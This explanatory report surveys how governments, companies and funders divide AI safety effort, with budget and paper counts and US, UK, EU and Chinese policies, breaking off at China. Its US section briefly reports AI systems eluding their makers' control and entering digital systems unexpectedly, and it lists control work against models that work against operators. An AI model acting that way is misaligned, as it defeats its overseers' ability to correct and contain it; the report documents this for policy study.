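# International coordination and disagreement over where AI safety effort should go

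## What is AI safety effort, and who decides where it goes?

AI safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and political attention that governments, companies and others devote to reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments and AI companies broadly agree that advanced AI should be safe, but they disagree about what to work on first. The order matters because money and skilled people are limited.

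When a government has a fixed budget for AI safety, the more it spends on one kind of work, the less it has for others. It could pay for tests of whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon, or for research on keeping highly autonomous systems under human direction. It could also pay to protect children from sexual images fabricated by AI tools, or to provide computing power to universities and firms in poorer countries.

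Spending on weapons tests, research on losing control of AI, child protection and computing access buys results that have no common unit. Weapons tests yield measurements. In an "uplift study", for example, researchers compare people who attempt a task with a model's help and people who attempt it without. Research on losing control of AI is closer to forecasting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes assessing that risk as more a predictive pursuit than an empirical science. It describes the science of child protection as comparatively mature, so money there mostly buys common standards and wider use of existing tools. Computing access is largely a matter of cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions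 of US dollars, and estimates that probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program. Most AI models today learn patterns from data, and the numbers they learn are called parameters, or weights. Training and running a model both take computing power ("compute"), which includes specialised chips and the software and data centres around them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it after release.

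An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct, though Bengio and colleagues use the term only when nobody has a clear path to regaining control. Societal resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse.

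Verification means checking that a claim about an AI system, its computing power or its use is true, for instance that a developer trained a model with no more computing power than it declared. Engineers also use the word more narrowly to mean showing that a system meets its specification, and Casper and Mindermann use it in this narrower sense.

Much current research takes "alignment" to mean getting AI to behave as intended, but *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers several ideals, including avoiding an AI takeover and socially judicious behaviour, and that these lead to competing technical priorities. Two laboratories could therefore both report spending on alignment while funding work with conflicting aims. Official vocabulary varies too. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what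 others call AI.

### What a decision-maker can direct

Someone who wants to shift effort can act on research, on safeguards in deployment, or on the resources that go into developing AI.

Research produces knowledge and methods, such as a harder test or a way of removing dangerous information from a model. Deployment safeguards are protections that a developer or operator puts around a system people use, such as filters on its answers, monitoring of accounts, and limits on what it may do without approval. Funding research does not guarantee safeguards. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the prominent ones. Market incentives alone did not get companies to apply these methods. A government that funds only new methods may therefore do little to reduce a well-understood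 harm.

Development resources are computing power, staff and the pace of training. A company can assign the same chips and engineers to making its next model more capable or to testing the current one, and it can delay a training run until its safety staff catch up. Shifting resources towards safety in these ways requires no new discovery, but it slows the company relative to its competitors.

The line between safety work and ordinary development is blurred, so it is hard to tell from a budget marked "safety" how much safety the money bought. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. The trained model gives fewer harmful answers, and customers also find it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives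 the technique as an example of a capability externality, a gain in a model's usefulness or power that is a by-product of safety research. Casper and Mindermann have a similar worry about "scalable oversight", in which less capable systems supervise more capable ones. They worry that developers could use these methods to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor.

### Kinds of safety work

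The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides technical safety research into four areas. The areas correspond to stages in a system's life, from early testing to the aftermath of an accident, and any kind of harm can appear in each.

| Area | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Estimate how likely and how severe a harm is | Uplift studies of biological or cyber misuse |
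| Building trustworthy systems | Define the behaviour wanted, build a system to match, and check that it does | Filtering weapons-related text out of training data |
| Control | Watch a finished system and intervene when it misbehaves | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; blocking an unsafe action |
| Societal resilience | Prepare for failures and misuse that happen anyway | Screening commercial DNA orders; shared incident reports |

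A single danger can call for work in all four stages. If a model might help a novice produce a pathogen, for example, evaluators can measure how much help it gives. Its developer can remove the relevant biology from the training data and watch for suspicious accounts once the model is on sale. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders in case the other measures fail. If the model is open-weight, much of the control stage no longer works, because users can disable the filters and run their own copies where the developer can't monitor them. Effort then has to move earlier, into the training data, or later, into resilience.

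The list doesn't favor any particular harm, but it does favor some ideas of safety over others. Casper and Mindermann limit it to technical research and concede that better tools do little to distribute AI's benefits fairly. The list has no separate row for computing access for poorer countries, one of the four claims on the imaginary budget.

### Who holds which levers

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, what information it has and how well it can respond. By that standard, companies come first because they own the models and decide how many people and chips go to safety, what tests a model must pass and whether to release it. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.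 These frameworks describe what a developer will do as its models become more capable, and often tie precautions to danger thresholds. Most such measures remain voluntary, and companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Casper and Mindermann note that some have revised their frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds or when new regulations took effect.

Governments can fund research, attach conditions to what they buy, and legislate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, legally requires some developers to assess risks. Governments can also affect the resources other countries have for developing AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, a policy that Bucknall and colleagues describe as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI. The World Internet Conference assessed the domestic capacity of 24 countries, using public information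 up to the end of August 2026, and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

A safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, whatever its official name. Britain's was first called the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. An institute's influence comes more from its expertise and access to models than from legal force. It chooses which dangers to test for, and others can adopt its methods. The Network is a ten-member group of safety institutes that began in November 2024 and was renamed in December 2025. In a pilot testing exercise, its members used evaluation software from two of the members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot.

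Private funders, mostly foundations and wealthy individuals, work through grants. They can fund a line of research before any government or company wants it, but they cannot make a developer use the results. Some also help set agendas. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that gives research grants, sat on the committee that steered the Singapore Consensus.

International bodies rarely have large safety budgets of their own, but they direct attention by convening governments, writing standards and assembling evidence. For example, governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* series, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. That edition makes no specific policy recommendations, but it narrows the scope to risks that arise at the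 frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that other work, including a United Nations scientific panel, considers the broader concerns. These reasons are sensible, but narrowing the scope was still a decision about priorities that no parliament voted on.

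### Coordination and collaboration

When several of these parties act on the same problem, they may do no more than agree, or they may work together. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as parties acknowledging shared views, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Collaboration is the joint pursuit of shared goals. Cooperation is their umbrella term for both. (Usage varies among scholars of international relations and management, as they acknowledge.)

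Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed it to reaffirm a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses, but it was not a joint effort to act on that intent. Their example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British safety institutes.

A government can sign a statement of shared aims without changing its domestic spending, but joint testing requires staff, access to models and some willingness to show the other side how it works. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that safety effort has shifted.

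### Facts, values and advantage

Disagreements about where AI safety effort should go can be about facts (which risk is largest), values (whose harm to prevent first) or advantage (who gains from the work). Most disputes involve more than one of these, but each needs a different remedy.

The factual disputes persist partly because the evidence is uneven. Bengio and colleagues drew on work published before December 2025 and found robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for risks from future capabilities rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The World Internet Conference ranks misuse and crime, damage to reliable information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. Thin evidence can mean that a danger is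 remote or that nobody yet knows how to measure it. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Two officials who agree on every probability can still divide the budget differently. One may put sexually explicit deepfakes of children first. Casper and Mindermann cite a UNICEF figure that 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported within a single year that someone had turned their images into such deepfakes. The other official may put an unlikely event first because it would kill far more people. A minister in a country with little access to AI may count exclusion itself as the harm. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, takes a related position in his foreword to the 2026 safety report. He ties AI safety in India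 and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to measure how much of the public argument about AI is factual and how much is moral. They used a group of language models to break 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and on jobs, opposing speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what current systems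 can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions.

Sorting the disagreements by type suggests which ones research could narrow. Data can correct a mistaken fact, a well-chosen test can help decide between two causal beliefs, and restating each side's terms can clear up a dispute over definitions. Differences in values require bargaining or a partial settlement. The finding that values play a small part in the largest debates needs some caution, though. Speakers left about 42 per cent of their value premises unstated, compared with 9 per cent of their factual ones, so the models had to infer much of the moral content. The speakers were also podcast guests with no budget to divide, and none of the five categories covers disputes in which the sides are seeking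 an advantage.

States and companies that agree on facts and values may still disagree about where safety effort should go, because each wants to protect its own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe a government that might refuse joint safety research because the results would raise AI capabilities everywhere, including capabilities it would rather keep to itself, or because a rival would learn more from the work than it would. More evidence about the risk does not remove that objection, but choosing a different project might, since some safety work reveals little that a competitor could use. A government that fears losing its lead can also hide this motive by arguing that the danger is unproven, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is sincere.

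## How much safety effort is there, and how is it divided?

Nobody tracks AI safety effort worldwide. Researchers have counted papers, and governments have published some budgets and staff numbers, but most company spending is private. In the available counts, safety is a small but growing share of published AI research. Government AI safety institutes are also small compared with the industry they study. The regular annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the larger ones, is well below the cost of developing a single leading AI system.

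### Research papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. It trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety-related articles from hundreds of millions of academic works. The first edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. The next, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023. In both editions, safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research. The number of safety papers published each year roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but the rest of the field was growing too.

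ETO defines safety very broadly. Its first edition included clusters of work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The 2 per cent therefore includes much research that has little to do with frontier models. The share also varies by country. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put it at 5 per cent for AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021.

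A newer data page, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and breaks the papers down by country.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth over the period | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
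| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |

An article with authors in two countries counts once for each. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so China's true total is higher. The apparent sharp fall in the American share from 30 per cent in the previous edition is probably an artefact of a change in ETO's data or classifier. Thirty per cent of that edition's 45,000 articles is about 13,500, which is more than the 11,829 American articles in the later and busier period. The growth rates are safer to compare because they come from a single edition, and they show Chinese output rising much faster than American.

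The ranking of companies depends heavily on the definition of safety research. ETO's top ten includes Microsoft (326 articles), IBM (241), Tencent (162) and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch (93), but not OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) counts safety papers among the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract, counting work on frontier AI and misaligned systems as safety but excluding work on fairness, reliability and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers), when one of the three conferences had not yet taken place.

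The 2 per cent and 8 per cent figures are not comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show that safety's share of AI research has grown. ETO uses a wider definition of safety and measures it against all AI research, while the conference study covers only the field's most selective venues. The conference figures are better evidence of a trend because they use the same method for every year.

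They also show which problems researchers work on.

| Research area | What researchers try to do | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what is happening inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep a model reliable when someone manipulates its inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
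| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems more capable than the supervisor | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when many AI systems interact | 45 |
| Control | Limit the damage from a model that may be working against its operators | 9 |
| Model organisms | Build a model with a known flaw in order to study it | 5 |
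| Biological risk | Reduce the danger of AI-assisted biological harm | 3 |

The first four areas account for 1,698 papers, or 73 per cent of the total. The low numbers at the bottom exaggerate how neglected those areas are, because much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the study does not cover. Work on biological risk may also go unpublished for security reasons or appear in biology journals. Even so, interpretability has more than ten times as many papers as tests for dangerous capabilities.

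### Public institutes

Britain has published the clearest budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, without saying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

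The American body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. In 2026, the Trump administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

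Published comparisons of the two institutes disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put British funding at almost six times American funding. The gap comes largely from a loan. Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan to the $10 million appropriation, which makes about $15 million for 2026. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also pays for AI safety work.)

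| Body | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m a year | Planned budget, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | October 2025 |
| | £120m | Additional money, no period given | October 2026 |
| | Over 100 | Technical staff | 2025–26 annual report |
| US CAISI (now CAISSI) | $10m | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 2026 |
| | About $15m | Appropriation plus half of the federal loan | July 2026 |
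| | Under a third of the UK institute's | Staff | July 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | All staff | 2026 |
| | Over 40 | Staff of its AI safety unit | 2026 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Launch funding | 2024 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m | Founding money for the research centre that hosts it | 2022 |

Several institutes are part of larger organisations, which makes their costs hard to isolate. Singapore designated an existing university research centre as its institute. Japan placed its institute in a government information-technology agency, and South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory.

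The American budget may soon grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents the administration's request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill would allow $20 million a year, although its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that the need was closer to $100 million. Not all of the increase would be safety money in the usual sense, because NIST plans to use it to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI as well as to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

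The same difficulty arises in counting staff at the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act but also promotes AI in industry, health and science. The European Commission lists six units in the office, only one of them for AI safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that this unit had over 40 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit shortly before the Commission gained new enforcement powers that August, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported 38 additional staff to monitor companies. The 40 or so people in the safety unit are a better basis for comparing Brussels with London than the office's full staff.

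The same amount of funding does not always buy the same amount of expertise. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology director, told the July hearing that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described similar hiring problems in Brussels, where the office had well over 100 responsibilities and had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring.

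### Companies

Companies publish some of their safety research but not what they spend on it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 on safe AI development into nine approaches. Delaney, Guest and Williams found few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design (building systems with safety guarantees from the start), and they did not expect the companies' incentives to change that.

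The 2026 conference study is newer but rougher. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Many of these papers are collaborations that other organisations led. When the study credited each paper to one leading organisation, Google DeepMind's total fell to 42.

The best-known public figure for computing power devoted to safety comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of highly capable systems. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

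### Private funders

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, dominates the visible grants. The conference study found 120 papers whose authors thanked it, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. These figures count papers and don't reflect the size of the grants.

Private funders and specialist safety organisations nevertheless account for a shrinking share of the field. In 2026 the study linked only 150 of 954 safety papers, about 16 per cent, to a funder or organisation on its list. It may have missed some links, but most of the growth in published safety work seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. Funders who want to change what the field works on therefore have to influence researchers they don't fund.

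### Safety money and total AI investment

Global investment in AI in 2026 runs to several hundred billion dollars, most of it for chips and data centres. The British institute's regular budget is worth about $80 million, going by the one-eighth ratio, and the American centre has about $15 million. Together they have $95 million. For every $100 billion that the industry invests, that is less than 0.1 per cent:

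$95 million ÷ $100,000 million = 0.095%

If investment were $500 billion, the figure would be about 0.02 per cent. It compares two of the public bodies that test frontier models with the industry that builds them, so it leaves out safety spending by companies, universities, foundations and every other government. A large gap is to be expected, because much of the investment goes on buildings and equipment, and testing a model costs far less than building it.

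Adding up budgets, grants and papers to get a full total would count some work twice. For example, the AI Security Institute has made more than £15 million in grants, including through the UK-led Alignment Project. This money appears in the institute's budget, and the results may appear again as university papers. Gifts in kind are also hard to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, to which the government is contributing £100 million. It is unclear whether the credits should count as safety spending by the companies or as support for a public project that uses their products.

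Company work is the hardest to classify because safety work and product development overlap, so the same engineer's salary could reasonably be counted under either. Unpublished work adds to the uncertainty. Companies have good reason to withhold some of it, since details of a safeguard can help people get around it.

### Areas that experts want to expand

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, asked 53 specialists for its *Expert Survey* (2025) to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research on importance and tractability (how much progress extra effort could bring). It combined the two ratings to rank where more research would do the most good. Tests for dangerous capabilities and work on interacting AI systems were among the areas that ranked highly.

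Comparing this with the conference counts suggests a mismatch. Dangerous-capability evaluations and multi-agent safety together account for 100 of the 2,328 papers, or 4.3 per cent. Delaney, Guest and Williams used a different method and also identified multi-agent safety as a gap.

The survey is weaker evidence of how the areas rank in detail. With 53 respondents and 105 areas, replacing a few respondents could move an area several places. The institute also asked about importance and tractability, not about how much work was already under way, so a high score does not by itself show that an area is neglected. Because the list covered technical research, a specialist who thought the most neglected task was protecting children or widening access to computing power had little chance to say so.

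### The proposal to spend one third

The best-known target for safety spending is at least one third of AI research and development budgets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote that share to safety and ethical use.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, while companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own. Several basic problems remained unsolved, including how to oversee such systems and how to understand their internal workings, and the paper did not expect more capable models to solve them automatically. Because research takes years, it called for safety funding before the systems were built.

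The target would require a very large change. An organisation that spends $98 million on capabilities and $2 million on safety would have to raise its safety spending to $49 million, nearly 25 times as much, to reach one third without cutting its work on capabilities. There might not be enough qualified researchers for such growth, at least at first.

The main objection is that a ratio doesn't measure the quality of the work. A company could get much closer to one third by reclassifying its alignment training, without doing anything new. It could also spend the full third on a popular subject such as interpretability and still leave the gaps the surveys found. A larger research budget also wouldn't make companies apply existing methods.

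One advantage of the one-third target is that parties with different priorities could accept it and still divide their own money as they liked. One government might be worried about weapons, for example, and another about child protection. But they would have to agree on what counts as safety, and outsiders would have to see the accounts.

No major AI company has published accounts showing that it meets the target. Whether a government meets it can depend entirely on what counts as safety spending. *Budget Bytes*, an analysis by the British technology trade association techUK, put the AI package in the autumn 2026 Budget at more than £700 million, of which at least £415 million, or about 59 per cent, was for "AI security". But £165 million of the security money is for biosecurity, including disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £130 million is for cyber defence. The AI Security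 Institute's £120 million is only about 17 per cent of the package. The Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, and including that would raise the share to roughly 23 per cent. The package is new money for selected programmes, not Britain's whole AI research budget, so even the 59 per cent figure would not show that Britain had met the target.

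## What do governments want safety effort spent on?

What a government makes compulsory, which agency it puts in charge and which work it pays for first are better evidence of what it wants than its budget or national strategy. Budgets are incomplete because a law can make companies pay for safety work that never appears in public accounts, and a president can give an intelligence agency a new task without new money. National strategies are a poor guide because most of them mention almost every risk.

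The United States and Britain concentrate on security threats, while the European Union makes companies consider a much wider range of harms. China's firmest rules concern political content. India and many other developing countries put access to AI first.

### United States

The Trump administration wants safety work to protect national security and keep the country ahead of its rivals. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. On this view, the country with the best AI will have military and economic power over the others, so losing the lead would itself be a security failure. The same reasoning supports testing models for dangerous abilities, which takes companies little time, but not licensing models, since delay helps China.

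The plan also includes technical safety research. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, highlights the plan's call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomes the plan's warning that the most powerful systems could soon create new national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists biosecurity measures and safeguards against deepfakes among the plan's contents.

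A month before the plan appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also directed the centre to check rivals' systems for back doors and resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

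A government that funds work only on demonstrable risks will tend to fund work on misuse first, because misuse is easier to measure than loss of control. This can happen even if its officials have no view about which is worse.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, also put cybersecurity first. It told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that crosses the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks the model's developer for up to 30 days' access before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, but the developer may decline. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety (such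 as aligning systems with human values) to AI security (such as protecting systems from cyberattack).

Secrecy makes this arrangement hard to judge. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money.

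Loss of control became a more prominent concern in autumn 2026. After reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six of them signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October a new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's topics as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The force is also building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar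 problems.

The accord's signers agreed to deadlines in December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and stop them from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The 2025 instructions to CAISI did not mention that danger.

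The US government has changed its method less than its list of risks. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. Officials have not always relied on companies to act voluntarily, though. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

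Consumer protection, privacy and civil rights rank lower. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows them. Federal law does cover some everyday harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or fabricated intimate images of people without their consent. But the Justice Department's newest AI task force focuses on misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

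The disagreement between the United States and other governments is therefore mostly about competitive advantage. They also disagreed about facts, but that gap seems to have narrowed, because American officials added loss of control to their list after the incidents of 2026. Those officials still oppose international rules because they want to keep the lead, and no incident has yet changed that.

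### United Kingdom

Britain also puts security first, but it started funding work on loss of control much earlier. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

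The British case for focusing on a few severe dangers is that protecting people from weapons and serious crime is a basic duty of the state, and that an institute working with the intelligence services can run tests that a university could not. A small staff also does better work on a few such dangers than on every complaint about AI. Ministers also argue on economic grounds that people and businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust the government to deal with the dangers.

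Alignment falls within this remit because a system that works against its operators is a security problem no matter who built it. The institute's 2025 research agenda covered autonomous systems, alignment and control, as well as cyber misuse and chemical or biological misuse. Its Alignment Project funds outside researchers.

The institute's narrow remit leaves bias and most consumer harms to other bodies. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, handles some complaints about automated decisions, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the law on illegal online content. The institute also has no general legal right to inspect a frontier model before release, so it relies on the developer's agreement.

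Britain and the European Union disagree mainly about values, particularly whether discrimination by AI systems deserves as much official attention as weapons and crime. Britain's disagreement with the United States was more about facts, as British officials thought the evidence on loss of control justified public research well before the US administration gave it comparable attention.

### European Union

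The European Union relies on law more than any other major government. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some practices, including social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people's behaviour and treat them worse in unrelated settings. It puts duties on the makers and users of systems for hiring, education, credit and policing. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models.

The argument for this breadth is that AI can cause harm without being powerful. A simple program that sorts job applications can reject thousands of qualified people for the wrong reasons, and they may never find out. European lawmakers treat that as a violation of fundamental rights, which the state must prevent whether or not something worse might happen later. They also doubt that companies will take expensive precautions by choice, and would rather have one set of rules for the whole EU than a separate set in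 each of its 27 member states.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to comply with the duties on general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Developers must always assess four dangers:

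- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, they gather evidence, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and compare the result with limits they set in advance. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They then send the AI Office a report on the model, and must report serious incidents, within two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

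Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show by other means that it complies with its duties under the Act. The maximum fine for breaching those duties is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Britain and the United States share Europe's concern about three of the four risks that it requires companies to assess. For frontier models, the main difference between Europe and the United States is that Europe makes this assessment compulsory. Their values differ more over the rest of the Act, which covers hiring, policing and similar uses. Competitive advantage also matters, because anyone who sells in the European market has to follow European rules, the kind of foreign regulation that Lutnick told CAISI to resist.

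The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of member states. Because the Act is otherwise broad, the AI Office has to spread a limited technical staff over many duties.

### China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese policy applies it to political order as well as to accidents and weapons. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

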